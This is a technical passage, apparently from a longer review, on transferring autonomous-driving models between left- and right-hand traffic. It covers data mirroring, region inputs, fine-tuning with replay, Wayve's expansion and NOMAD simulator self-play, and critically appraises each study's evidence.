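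Vehicle signals mirror well because cars respond almost symmetrically to left and right steering. *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles through Input Selection* (Schäfke, Ehlers and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to estimate sideways speed using data from a compact car, then tested it on an SUV and a van. Mirroring some of the training data reduced the error by 11% on the SUV and 8% on the van, averaged over nine training runs. It also reduced the imbalance in the original data, where 56% of the cornering was to the right. The drives took place on a test track, so the result supports mirroring a vehicle's motion but not the traffic around it.

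A developer can catch many mistakes in the transformation by drawing the mirrored 3D boxes on the mirrored images to see whether they line up, and by comparing the mirrored steering angle with the direction the mirrored path bends. Applying the transformation twice is a poor check, because the data return to their original form even if the developer forgot to change the sign of the steering angle.

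### What mirroring assumes about steering

Let x be everything the function receives, M the full transformation, and f(x) the steering angle that a good driver would choose, with left as positive. Mirroring assumes that:

f(Mx) = −f(x)

If the correct action in an American scene is to steer 5° to the left, the correct action in its mirror image is to steer 5° to the right. Speed and braking should stay the same.

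The equation can hold only if x indicates which side traffic uses. The view ahead from the middle of an empty, unmarked road may be its own mirror image. Then Mx = x, and the only steering angle that satisfies the equation is zero. But a driver there should move right in the United States and left in Britain. A developer who wants one function for both countries can include the traffic side in x, so that M switches it too.

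Without that input, mixing original and mirrored scenes creates the same ambiguity as mixing recordings from countries that drive on the right and on the left, and can make the car drive in the middle of an empty road. Both *Robust Behavioral Cloning* and *Behavioral Cloning Models Reality Check for Autonomous Driving* (2024) mirrored images with 50% probability to balance left and right turns. This makes sense on a track without oncoming traffic but can be dangerous on a two-way road.

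A mixture can also teach the function a misleading cue. Lettering is reversed in every left-hand scene and normal in every right-hand scene, so a network could learn to choose its side of the road from the lettering. It would then keep right in Britain, where the lettering is normal. Removing the text may not be enough, because Lin and colleagues showed that even traces of image processing can reveal a flip. Adding some real left-hand recordings would make the cue less reliable. Nobody appears to have tested a driving function for this failure.

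Forgetting to negate the steering labels is more serious. Suppose an American road bends left and the driver steers 5° left. In the mirrored image the road bends right, but the label is still 5° left. A function trained only on such data learns to steer the wrong way in every bend and to increase any deviation from its lane.

If the developer adds the wrongly labelled images to an equal number of originals, similar bends are labelled 5° left and 5° right equally often. The steering angle with the lowest squared error is then zero, so the car drives straight ahead.

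### What does not mirror

Mirroring reverses text and numbers, so a network may learn to read signs that don't exist. Roboflow's *flip augmentation*, a guide for image-recognition developers, also warns that a left-turn sign becomes a right-turn sign while its label stays the same. A developer can correct this by swapping the two labels, but neither mirroring nor relabeling turns an American warning sign, usually a yellow diamond, into a British one, usually a red triangle.

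Mirroring also leaves traffic lights on the far side of the junction, where American junctions usually have them. British junctions have a light near the stop line, often with another beyond the junction. Claims Journal (2026), reporting on the American developer Nuro's system in Tokyo, lists signs, lane markings, signals and the side of the road people drive on among the significant differences between Japan and the US.

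Some traffic rules become wrong when reflected. In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping. Mirrored, this becomes a left turn at a red light, which is illegal in Britain. The "Pittsburgh left", a customary left turn ahead of oncoming traffic, becomes a right turn that British drivers would not expect. Zhu and colleagues also cite priority to the right as a regional rule, which applies at unmarked junctions in Germany. Reflecting German recordings turns it into priority to the left, but drivers in Australia, where traffic keeps left, also give way to the right at such junctions.

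Mirrored American data doesn't include Melbourne's hook turn. To keep the tram tracks in the middle of the road clear, drivers turning right at certain junctions in the city centre must start from the left, move forward to the far side of the junction, and wait until the lights on the street they are entering turn green. A mirrored American left turn is a right turn from near the centre of the road, which is correct at most Australian junctions but wrong at these.

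The vehicle may be asymmetric too. Mirroring turns a left-hand-drive car into a right-hand-drive one and moves an off-centre camera to the other side. This is useful if the company plans to use such a car in Britain. If it sends the same left-hand-drive car there with the same camera position, as Waymo did with its Jaguars, the mirrored images show the road from slightly the wrong place.

Finally, mirroring leaves road design unchanged. Wide American lanes stay wide, and a dataset with few roundabouts still has few. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, mirroring the test maps only marginally improved the success rate between Boston and Singapore.

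### The experiment with Australian highways

The most direct test of mirrored training data is *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues, 2025). The study used two networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image: PilotNet, a fairly simple network that NVIDIA developed for driving, and ResNet, which is deeper. The data for driving on the right came from an NVIDIA dataset recorded in the US.

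The left-hand data consists of 30,000 frames from five hours and five minutes of highway driving in Queensland, Australia, chosen for varied steering so that long straight stretches would not dominate. The top 400 pixels of each 1920 × 1200 image were cropped off, and the rest was shrunk to 200 × 66.

They compared four training strategies:

- train on US data
- train on flipped US data
- train on US data, then fine-tune on Australian data
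- train on flipped US data, then fine-tune on Australian data

Initial training made 50 passes through the US data, and fine-tuning made 15 passes through the Australian data. All the networks then predicted steering angles on Australian highways.

Mehraban and colleagues also used a method called integrated gradients to calculate how strongly different parts of the image influenced each prediction. They averaged the resulting attention maps over a random set of test images and divided the influence between the areas left of the lane, inside it and right of it. In the table, the error is the mean squared steering error, and "correlation" is their label for how well the predictions agree with the true steering angles.

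| Network and training | Error | "Correlation" | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet, US | 343.59 | −0.18 | 25.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| PilotNet, flipped US | 930.03 | −0.47 | 74.97% | 21% | 4.42% |
| PilotNet, US then Australia | 4.17 | 0.22 | 41.16% | 48.46% | 10.3% |
| PilotNet, flipped US then Australia | 3.51 | 0.44 | 53.35% | 27% | 19.2% |
| ResNet, US | 359.57 | 0.12 | 16.14% | 32.08% | 51.77% |
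| ResNet, flipped US | 824.27 | −0.55 | 64.92% | 15.9% | 19.17% |
| ResNet, US then Australia | 4.18 | 0.52 | 43.95% | 27.1% | 28.93% |
| ResNet, flipped US then Australia | 3.88 | 0.55 | 52.19% | 27.94% | 19.85% |

Networks trained only on flipped data made much worse predictions than those trained on the original US data. After fine-tuning, however, the networks that started with flipped data did best, with an error 15.8% lower for PilotNet and 7.2% lower for ResNet. Mehraban and colleagues conclude that a network learns the layout of left-hand roads early on from flipped data, and that fine-tuning then corrects the mistakes caused by reversed signs and text.

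### Problems with the evidence

The errors before fine-tuning are too large for the traffic side to be a likely explanation. PilotNet's "correlations" are the slopes of lines fitted to its predictions. The slope of 0.22 for the version that went from US to Australian data means that its predictions rose by only 0.22° for each extra degree of true steering. This shortfall adds (1 − 0.22)² times the variance of the true angles to the error. Since the total error was 4.17, the variance was at most about 7 square degrees. A model that always predicted the average steering angle would thus have an error of at most about 7, compared with 344 for the US model and 930 for the flipped one.

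On a gently curving highway, the US version of PilotNet swung between 50° one way and 40° the other, which driving on the other side of the road shouldn't cause. The camera and vehicle also changed between the two datasets, and either change could cause such swings. A camera at a different height or angle changes where the lane lines appear, and another car may need a different steering-wheel angle for the same bend. Fine-tuning on Australian data corrects for all of these changes at once, so the large improvement doesn't measure adaptation to left-hand traffic.

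Reversed text is also a weak explanation for the poor result with flipped data. The images were only 66 pixels high, so most lettering would have been unreadable in either direction.

Incorrect steering labels are another possible cause. Mehraban and colleagues describe flipping the images horizontally but don't say whether they also negated the steering angles. If they didn't, the flipped networks would have learned to steer the wrong way, which could explain the values of −0.47 and −0.55. But PilotNet also had a negative slope after training on the original data, so the negative sign doesn't prove that the labels were wrong.

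A sign error alone also couldn't explain the size of the flipped model's error. If a model predicted every angle perfectly but with the wrong sign, each error would be twice the true angle. If the true angles average about zero, the mean squared error would then be four times the variance, or about 28 at most. The remaining error, up to 930, must have another cause, such as the change of camera or vehicle.

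A simple control would help separate these explanations. A network trained on mirrored US images should do about as well on mirrored US test images as the original network does on normal US test images. If it does much worse, the developer probably made a mistake in the mirroring. If it does equally well but fails in Australia, the cause is some other difference between the datasets.

The gain after fine-tuning is more relevant to developers, but it is small. The square root of the error is about 2.04° without flipping and 1.87° with it for PilotNet, and 2.04° and 1.97° for ResNet. Mehraban and colleagues give one result per strategy and don't report how much it would vary between training runs. Schäfke and colleagues repeated their runs and found that one apparent improvement of 3% was within the normal variation. Mehraban and colleagues also didn't train a network on Australian data alone,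 so their experiment can't show how much either kind of US data helped.

The attention maps don't settle the question, because more attention to the left can accompany either better or worse steering. Mehraban and colleagues regard it as a sign of adaptation, and after fine-tuning, flipping raised it from 41% to 53% for PilotNet and from 44% to 52% for ResNet. But attention to the left was highest in the flipped networks without fine-tuning, which made the worst predictions.

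The test was also open-loop, so the network's predictions never steered the car. Small errors that are always in the same direction could take a car out of its lane even if the average error were low. Highways also contain few of the situations where the traffic side matters most. Mehraban and colleagues excluded urban driving, so their results don't show whether mirroring teaches a network to turn across oncoming traffic or give way at a roundabout.

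### When to use mirrored data

Mirroring is most likely to help a predictor or planner that works from the positions of lanes and road users, because these inputs contain no lettering or camera traces. The developer should remove manoeuvres that are illegal in the new country, such as turns on red. The function can then learn the basic geometry of left-hand traffic, such as where oncoming cars pass and which turns cross their path.

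Mirroring can also help object detectors, although many already train on mirrored scenes. When Yang and colleagues added random flips to the training of a detector that uses camera and lidar data, its accuracy on KITTI rose from 44.8 to 51.0. The gain was smaller, from 61.9 to 63.6, when the training also included rotated and rescaled scenes. KITTI was recorded in Germany, where traffic keeps right, so these gains reflect more varied training data, not better performance in left-hand traffic. Networks that read signs should train on unflipped images.

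For a planner that works directly from camera images, mirrored data are a reasonable starting point before fine-tuning on local recordings. The Australian experiment weakly supports this, and comparing the two starting points takes little extra work once the local recordings exist. Replacing local recordings with mirrored data is much riskier, because the planner would be trained without any examples of local signs, signals or road design.

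Mirrored scenes can also make a coverage report misleading. Reflecting a complete right-hand dataset would fill all 16 left-hand combinations in the earlier example without adding any British roads. Developers should therefore count mirrored and recorded scenes separately. They should also keep each mirrored scene in the same training or test set as its original. Otherwise, they could train the function on a roundabout in Boston and then test it on the mirror image as if it were a new scene.

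## Adding local driving data

Recordings from the new country include details that mirrored scenes lack, such as its road signs, junction layouts and driving habits. Suppose a developer has a function trained in the United States and a few hundred hours of driving from Britain. The simplest option is to fine-tune the function on the British recordings alone. The Queensland study used this approach with about five hours of highway driving. A second option is to retrain the function on a mixture of American and British recordings. A third is to train on the mixture and give the function its region as an extra input, which researchers call conditioning on the region.

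The best choice depends partly on where the vehicles will go. Fine-tuning may be enough for a robotaxi that never leaves London, because it doesn't matter if its driving function no longer works well in Boston. A private car that takes the Channel Tunnel to France has to handle both sides of the road on the same day.

### Why a mixture needs a cue for the traffic side

In the earlier example of an empty road, where drivers keep 1.75 metres from the centre and 10% of the data are left-hand, a function trained on squared error aimed 1.4 metres to the right in every country. Most roads offer some clue to the traffic side, but a weak clue may not be enough. Write P(left | o) for the probability that a scene with input o comes from left-hand traffic. The position with the lowest squared error, in metres to the right of the centre, is then:

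1.75 × (1 − 2 · P(left | o))

Suppose one kind of hedge is nine times as common in left-hand scenes as in right-hand ones. If 10% of the data are left-hand, a scene with such a hedge is equally likely to come from either side (0.1 × 9 against 0.9 × 1), so the function aims for the middle of the road. If the shares are equal, a scene with the hedge has a 90% chance of being left-hand, and the function aims 1.4 metres left of the middle. Collecting more left-hand data or sampling it more often therefore makes weak clues more useful in Britain, but it also makes the function more likely to go left when that hedge appears in America.

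A region input removes the ambiguity, because P(left | o) is then 0 or 1 on every road. But the input has to be correct. If it is still set to "France" after the car has come back through the Channel Tunnel, the function may keep right in Kent, so the developer should check the input against the map or the lane arrows.

Map data can also provide the cue if the map gives each lane's direction. When all the recordings come from right-hand traffic, a function that always keeps right fits them as well as one that follows the lane direction. If 10% of the scenes come from left-hand traffic, the function that always keeps right is 3.5 metres off in those scenes, while the one that follows the lane direction fits every scene, so training favours following the lane direction. *TerraZero* attributes its policy's good results in Singapore to varied vehicle dynamics and rewards for progress along the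 road. But that policy learned from rewards, so the result doesn't show how well imitation learning would use the same map.

Some planners output several possible paths with a probability for each. Such a planner can output one path on the right and one on the left instead of averaging them into a path down the middle. It still has to choose one. If it takes the most probable path, it drives on the side of the road most common in the training data, and if it draws a path at random, it sometimes picks the wrong side. Multiple outputs are therefore useful alongside a region input or a map, but can't replace them.

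How much left-hand-traffic data to include is mostly an open question. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares planners trained on two different splits of the same recordings. In places where neither split had a training drive, the LTF planner scored 2.8 points higher when trained on the split with more Singapore scenes. The larger Singapore share is a plausible cause, according to the paper, but the splits also differ in other ways.

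### AnyD, an early region-conditioned model

Zhu and colleagues built AnyD to drive in many cities with one network. The network receives a front camera image, the vehicle's speed, a navigation command such as "turn left" and an index that identifies the city. An image network produces 512 feature maps, each showing how strongly a visual pattern appears in different parts of the image. The city index selects a list of learned numbers, and an attention module uses this list and the image features to calculate a weight for each feature map.

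The module does this with three heads, each of which produces its own set of weights. It also calculates how much each head should count in the current city. The planner then uses the reweighted feature maps to predict five positions over the next 2.5 seconds. The cities share almost all of the network, and the city index changes only which visual features influence the path. Zhu and colleagues report that a distinction between left-hand and right-hand driving emerged in the heads.

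Training adds two terms to the ordinary imitation loss. The first makes the path predicted for the actual command closer to the human driver's path than the paths predicted for other commands are, which gives rarely used commands more training. The second makes the mix of heads similar for scenes from the same city and different for scenes from different cities.

The training set had 245,000 samples from ten American cities and Singapore. The 20,000 samples from nuScenes were split between Singapore and Boston, so left-hand traffic was probably only about 4% of the data. The table compares ways of using the location. The error is the average distance between predicted and recorded positions across all 11 cities.

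| Use of the location | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.16 m |
| City added to the image features | 1.14 m |
| City predicted as an extra training task | 1.15 m |
| Attention module, imitation loss only | 1.09 m |
| Attention module, both extra loss terms (AnyD) | 1.05 m |

Simply adding the city to the input barely helped, so the way a network uses the location seems to matter. In Singapore, the error fell only from 1.10 to 1.03 metres, one of the smallest gains among the 11 cities. Two older models that received no location, TCP and CILRS, did slightly better there than AnyD, with errors of 1.01 and 1.02 metres.

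One likely reason is that most images of Singapore already show which side traffic uses. The test was also open-loop, so the vehicle always started on the correct side. The table therefore supports the claim that location helps with general differences between cities more strongly than the claim that it helps with a change of side.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, with left-hand traffic and behaviour that varied between towns. The average share of the route completed rose from 50% for an earlier planner to 69% for AnyD, and the driving score, which also accounts for infractions, rose from 0.36 to 0.50. Unlike the earlier planner, AnyD uses the location, but it also has a different architecture. In the open-loop test, the change of architecture alone accounted for about 40% of the improvement, so it probably explains some of the closed-loop gain too.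 Zhu and colleagues describe the overall success rates as quite low.

A city index also makes expansion harder. AnyD has no learned numbers for London, so a developer would have to train them on local data or reuse Singapore's. A separate input for the traffic side would carry over between countries, though it would work best with data from several countries that drive on the left, not just Singapore.

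Later work has used location in other ways. *Dynamically Local-Enhancement Planner for Large-Scale Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a comparison model that switches between complete regional policies, or experts, according to location. This prevents interference between regions, but the model grows with every region added. Ma and colleagues train a vision-language model to store each country's traffic rules in its parameters. The model receives only the scene and the question when it answers a question about driving, so an empty road would still be ambiguous if neither the scene nor the question revealed the country.

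Switching between experts also helps only if one of them suits the new place. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a planner with four experts on three unfamiliar maps in Japan. They measured the largest sideways distance between the planned path and the line of the starting lane. Always using the expert from the nearest training site gave an average of 13.74 metres, and none of the seven automatic selection methods tested on all three maps did better. Choosing the best expert for each scene in hindsight would have reduced the average by only 0.9 metres.

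### Wayve's move from Britain to the United States

The best-known commercial example is Wayve, which developed its driving model in Britain and expanded to the United States in late October 2024. According to the company's release, printed in Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, the model performed nearly as well as it did in Britain after training on 500 hours of American data collected over eight weeks. Its new skills included turning right on red, merging onto freeways and turning left across oncoming traffic.

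EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve first tried the model in the United States without any training on right-hand roads, and it performed poorly. By the company's figures, performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data, and a further 400 hours "led to a 40X improvement". Neither account describes the early failures in detail, but the model may well have tended to keep left, as the Singapore-trained policy of Wang and colleagues did in Boston.

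If the model became 40 times better overall and ended near its British level, the zero-shot model must have been about 40 times worse on American roads than in Britain. If the 40-fold gain came on top of the fivefold one, it was about 200 times worse. Local data evidently made a large difference, and without it the model was far from ready for American roads.

Wayve then tested the model in Germany before training it on German data. It performed three times better than it had at first in the United States, but still about 13 times worse than in Britain, if all these multiples use the same scale. Wayve attributes the better start to more diverse training data. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that the model had already learned in the United States to drive on the right, as it had to in Germany.

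The release also says that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in all three countries more than training on local data alone. This is the most useful claim for a developer choosing between the two. But the supporting chart that EV Magazine reproduces covers an earlier comparison, in which models trained on British and American data had a lower loss in every region, including Germany. A lower loss means predictions were closer to the recordings, but it doesn't guarantee better driving.

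These are all Wayve's own results, and the two accounts leave out much of what an outsider would need to check them. They don't define "performance" or give its value in any country, and they omit the number of test miles, the routes and how often a safety driver intervened. A 40-fold improvement could mean one intervention every 40 miles or every 4,000, depending on the starting rate. The accounts also leave out how much British data the original model was trained on, so a smaller developer can't assume that 500 hours would be enough.

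Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving by a single model in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia, with no fine-tuning for any region. Wayve had no previous data from 14% of the cities (about 13) and only sparse data from partners for another 47%. The training data included recordings by its own fleets in London and Tokyo, where traffic keeps left, and in Stuttgart and the San Francisco Bay Area, where it keeps right, so the tour tested the model in new cities but not on an unfamiliar side of the road. Wayve gives no intervention rates for the tour.

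By February 2026, the count had passed 500 cities, according to a release from the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The release calls these drives zero-shot, meaning that the model was not fine-tuned for the particular city. The model had trained on data from more than 70 countries, so most of these drives may have taken place in countries covered by its training data.

Wayve's reported results suggest that adding Japanese data didn't make its driving model worse in its older markets. EVMagz reports that Wayve doubled the model's performance in Japan within a month, with local recordings making up 1% of the data. After three months, with a 2% share, Wayve claimed that the model had improved everywhere, by as much as 150% in Britain, 190% in Germany, 210% in the US and 275% in Japan. But UKTN (2025) describes the measure behind the early improvement as an internal company metric, and other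 changes to the model over those three months could have contributed to the gains. Japan also drives on the left, so Wayve's British data already covered that part of the task.

### Choosing which scenes to collect and label

Most local driving is uneventful, so the choice of scenes matters as well as the number of hours. A coverage list helps a developer decide where to send vehicles. For a move to Britain, the first trips should include roundabouts, turns across oncoming traffic and narrow roads without markings, by day and by night. Wayve checked its progress in a similar way, measuring pass rates for skills such as handling four-way stops as its American training data grew from 10 to 500 hours.

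After collecting recordings, the developer can choose which ones to label and train on. Yasarla and colleagues select the scenes where their model is least certain. The model stores reference scenes, each represented by a list of numbers and linked to the path a human drove. It predicts a path for a new scene from the most similar references. If no reference is similar, the variance of the prediction is high, and the scene is a candidate for labelling.

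They tested this by fine-tuning SparseDrive-S on small parts of the training data from a new city. The table shows the average path error in metres.

| Local data used | Boston to Singapore, random | Boston to Singapore, uncertain | Singapore to Boston, random | Singapore to Boston, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 | 0.904 | 1.014 | 1.014 |
| 5% | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.767 | 0.745 |
| 10% | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.753 | 0.719 |
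| 15% | 0.823 | 0.793 | 0.711 | 0.678 |
| All | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.671 | 0.671 |

Choosing uncertain scenes was better than choosing at random in every case, but the direction of the move made a much larger difference. In Boston, 15% of the data, chosen by uncertainty, produced 98% of the full set's improvement, while in Singapore the same share produced only 31%. The experiment does not explain this difference, but it shows that a result for one move may be a poor guide to how much data the reverse move needs.

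Collision rates are less informative here. After fine-tuning on a random 5% of the Singapore data, the collision rate was 0.198%, compared with 0.174% without any local data. The whole validation set has about 6,000 samples, so this apparent worsening is a difference of one or two samples at most.

Selecting uncertain scenes can also miss scenes that need labels when the traffic side changes. An empty British lane may resemble an American reference scene so closely that the variance is low and the method skips it, even though the old action is most wrong there. A sensible compromise is to reserve part of the labelling budget for scenes from the coverage list and a random sample, and to use the rest for uncertain scenes.

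Such selection saves labelling and training time, but someone still has to drive the routes first. Public datasets can supply some of the recordings. PhysicalAI-AV covers more than 2,500 cities, according to NVIDIA, but it may contain only right-hand traffic, so it would be more useful to a company moving from Britain to Germany than to one moving in the other direction.

### Losing the old side of the road

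Fine-tuning on British recordings alone creates the opposite coverage gap. The training loss no longer includes scenes with right-hand traffic, so nothing in it preserves the function's ability to drive in the United States. On an empty road, training replaces the old action with the new one, because the same input is now paired with a path on the left. Researchers call this erasure of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

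The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old recordings into the fine-tuning data. A developer who no longer has the old recordings can instead penalise changes to the network. A method called L2-SP penalises any movement away from the old parameters. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) applies a stronger penalty to the parameters that mattered most for the earlier task:

L_total(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

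F_i estimates how sensitive the old predictions are to parameter i, and λ sets the penalty's strength. A higher λ preserves more of what the function learned before but limits how much it learns about the new place.

Li and colleagues compared these methods using 20 scenes from one of their unfamiliar Japanese maps. For replay, they added 200 scenes from the four original sites. The table shows the average sideways distance on the unfamiliar maps and the total increase in that distance across the four original sites, both averaged over eight training runs.

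| Training | New maps | Increase at old sites |
|---|---|---|
| None (expert from the nearest site) | 12.4 m | 0 m |
| New scenes with L2-SP | 4.04 m | 37.8 m |
| New scenes with EWC | 8.20 m | 4.7 m |
| New scenes with replay | 6.91 m | 0.9 m |

L2-SP gave the lowest distance on the new maps but did little to prevent forgetting, which replay nearly eliminated. Results varied considerably between runs. One version of the planner trained with replay reached 4.26 metres, much better than the average of 6.91 metres, so a single successful run would have been misleading.

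The distances in this experiment are a poor measure of how well the planner drives, because they are measured from the line of the starting lane and even a perfect turn at a junction would produce a large one. After replay, the planned paths also covered an average of 187 metres in eight seconds, or about 84 km/h, which is implausibly fast for a research campus, a suburb and a park. The new scenes contained no other road users, and Li and colleagues trained on rewards calculated from maps and routes, without recordings of human driving. Most of the sites are in Japan as well, so the traffic side was not the main change. The comparison is useful evidence about forgetting, but replay still needs to be tested on a real change of traffic side.

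A separate experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the average sideways distance can improve while the driving gets worse. They fine-tuned a planner on the three American cities in nuPlan and tested it in Singapore. The average sideways distance fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, but in closed-loop simulation the driving score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and the score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. In another case, a model had small sideways distances because it hardly moved, covering only 12 metres in eight seconds.

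To check for forgetting, a developer should therefore set aside a test set from the old country and run it in closed loop before and after fine-tuning. Junctions, roundabouts and empty roads should have separate scores, since a good average on busy streets can hide a change on quiet ones. Comparing the results scenario by scenario is more informative than comparing totals. If a function passes 950 of 1,000 American scenarios before fine-tuning and 945 afterwards, the net loss of 5 could consist of 40 new failures and 35 new passes. The standard error of the net change would then be about √75, or 8.7 scenarios, so the total can't show whether the function got worse. But if most of the 40 new failures are left turns across oncoming traffic, they can show that it got worse at those turns.

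A function with a region input should also be tested to see whether it uses that input. On an empty, unmarked road, switching the input from the United States to Britain should move the planned path from the right side to the left. If the path stays where it is, the function has learned to ignore the input and is relying on other clues in the scene.

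## Adapting without recorded local driving

Fine-tuning, replay and region inputs all require recordings of driving on the new roads. A developer with no recordings from Britain can still obtain a map of its roads and a copy of its traffic rules, and can generate artificial images of its streets. Researchers have proposed each as a substitute for local recordings. Using the map has produced the best results so far, though only in simulation.

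### Practising on the new city's map

NOMAD, the adaptation method that Wang and colleagues tested between Boston and Singapore, replaces local recordings with practice in a simulator. It starts from a policy trained by imitation in the old city. From the new city it needs a map that shows each lane and its direction, and rough figures for traffic density and speed limits. For a move from Boston to Singapore, it works as follows:

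1. The software takes a segment of the Singapore map and draws a traffic density at random from a range typical of the city.
2. It places moving vehicles on the lanes, facing the direction of travel, and sometimes adds parked ones. Vehicles start at least 5 metres apart, or further if they are moving fast.
3. Each moving vehicle gets a goal further along its lane or a connecting one. The goal is about nine seconds away at the starting speed, so a car that starts at 5 metres per second has to travel about 45 metres.
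4. Copies of one policy drive all the moving vehicles for nine seconds, choosing a movement ten times a second.
5. The software scores what each vehicle did, updates the shared policy and starts again.

Researchers call this kind of training self-play. A vehicle gets +1 for coming within 2 metres of its goal, −0.75 for each step in a collision and −0.75 for each step off the road. A car that reaches its goal but spends two steps off the road while cutting a corner therefore scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

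These rewards say nothing about smooth or considerate driving, so NOMAD also penalises the policy for departing from the Boston policy, which learned from people. Write π_0 for the Boston policy and π_θ for the one in training. NOMAD maximises:

J(θ) = J_PPO(θ) − λ · E[(1/H) Σ D_KL(π_0(·|o_t) ‖ π_θ(·|o_t))]

J_PPO comes from proximal policy optimisation, a standard method for learning from rewards. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. H is the number of steps (90), the sum runs over those steps, E is the average over simulated drives, and λ is 0.08. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones:

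D_KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ) = Σ π_0(a|o_t) · ln(π_0(a|o_t) / π_θ(a|o_t))

This sum runs over the possible actions a. Suppose there are only two, and that on some Singapore street the Boston policy gives drifting right a probability of 90% and staying left 10%. If the new policy reverses these figures, D_KL is 1.76, and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of 0.14. If it reduces drifting right to 1%, the penalty rises to 0.31.

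Wang and colleagues chose this form of the penalty so that the policy would keep human habits that still work. When the traffic side changes, however, it also heavily penalizes the policy for dropping the old habit completely. In their tests, a larger λ made the driving more realistic but reduced the success rate.

No reward depends directly on the side of the road, so the policy has to learn the correct side mainly from the starts and goals, which lie in the correct lanes. A car in the middle of the oncoming lane is about 3.5 metres to one side of its goal, so it misses the 2-metre target. The policy could also learn from head-on collisions, but the generated scenes are nearly empty. The median scene has four vehicles on about 10 kilometres of lane, and the typical distance to the nearest vehicle is 124 metres, compared with 27 metres in the recordings. A car could cross to the wrong side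 between its start and its goal without losing any reward, as long as it met no other traffic and returned in time to reach the goal.

### How well the adapted policies drove

The table shows results on 800 recorded Singapore scenarios that the policies had not trained on.

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Boston imitation policy | 42.3% | 0.680 |
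| Singapore imitation policy | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Self-play in Singapore from scratch | about 99% | about 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human driving, converted to the policy's actions | 88.3% | 0.806 |

NOMAD has a range of scores because Wang and colleagues saved the policy at many points in training and kept the versions with the best trade-offs between success and realism. The most successful version is slightly less realistic than the others.

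NOMAD has a higher success rate than the human drives only because the human paths were rounded to the 256 values the policy can choose from for each part of a movement. This rounding makes some of the human paths miss the goal. Without it, the human drives have a success rate of 100% and a realism score of 0.858.

Outcomes that involved leaving the road, the largest problem before adaptation, fell from 36.0% for the Boston policy to 0.9% for NOMAD. Timeouts fell from 20.5% to 6.5%, and outcomes with a collision from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the move from Singapore to Boston, the total failure rate fell from 63.3% to 13.6%, but the five training runs varied more.

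NOMAD also did much better than the policy trained on Singapore recordings, but that policy had only eight hours of driving to learn from and no practice in the simulator. For a fairer comparison of maps and recordings, Wang and colleagues gave a Singapore imitation policy the same amount of self-play as NOMAD, using both generated and recorded scenes. This policy did modestly better than NOMAD. Local recordings were still useful, but the map and the practice provided most of the gain.

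Learning from human driving first was important for realism. A policy that practised in Singapore from scratch reached almost every goal, and Wang and colleagues report that its best version was more realistic than either imitation policy. But its realism levelled off at about 0.65–0.70, compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD. It matched human speeds and accelerations especially poorly. NOMAD did better, although its score for them fell from about 0.51 to 0.42 during training.

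Wang and colleagues also tested whether the Singapore map was necessary by training a policy with imitation and self-play in Boston only. In Singapore, it did better than the Boston imitation policy but far worse than NOMAD. This seems to conflict with *TerraZero*, whose policy did well in Singapore after practising only on American maps. But that policy had more varied training and a penalty for driving against the lane direction. The Boston self-play policy had no such penalty and practised in one city, on 3,200 recorded scenes. NOMAD had 25,600 generated scenes, so the map wasn't the only difference between it and the Boston self-play policy. Practice elsewhere may therefore be enough if it is varied and includes such a penalty, but a developer who has a local map has little reason not to use it.

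Each adaptation took one billion simulated steps and 72 hours on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. If each step covers a tenth of a second of one vehicle's driving, that is about 28,000 hours of practice. Most of the improvement came in the first 600 million steps. Adapting this way is cheap compared with sending vehicles and drivers to another country, if the map already exists.

### What the simulated city leaves out

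None of the main scores directly measures whether a car keeps to the correct side of the road. The map-based part of the realism score rose from about 0.55 to 0.87, but it measures departures from the road and the distance to the nearest edge, which is about the same in either lane of a two-lane road. In the published examples, the adapted policy keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, and every car reaches its goal.

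NOMAD still had a large lead over the unadapted policy in the test where the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. This test gives broader evidence because those vehicles stayed on the correct side of the road whatever the policy did.

They also mixed vehicles from different training runs to check whether each run had produced its own conventions. Success rates hardly changed, which is good evidence against conventions peculiar to one run. But all the runs started from imitation of driving in the same city and stayed close to that behavior. If they had all kept some of the Boston habit, their vehicles would still have driven successfully together.

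The experiment also used a little more local information than a map. Wang and colleagues estimated Singapore's traffic density from recorded scenes and, because the map had no speed limits, substituted the highest recorded starting speed in each segment. They did not use the recorded paths for training. Posted limits and traffic sensors could provide the same information. Moderate errors in the density made almost no difference, but large errors clearly reduced the success rate.

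A more serious limitation is that the policy receives the positions of lanes and vehicles directly, so it never has to find a faded lane marking in a camera image. It also changes its position and heading directly, without simulated tyres or steering. The generated scenes contain vehicles but no pedestrians or cyclists, and running a red light carries no penalty. A policy could therefore score well without learning when a British driver may enter a junction.

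Missing map data limited the practice driving. The maps didn't show where cars park along the kerb, so the software couldn't place parked cars realistically. In one test scene with many parked cars, the adapted policy drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. In another, a vehicle that started in an unmapped area, such as a car park, drove erratically.

A map also can't show local customs. A policy practising in a simulated Pittsburgh would meet only copies of itself, so it wouldn't learn to expect the "Pittsburgh left" unless the copies happened to develop it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that their policies are ready for real roads.

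### Giving the planner a rulebook

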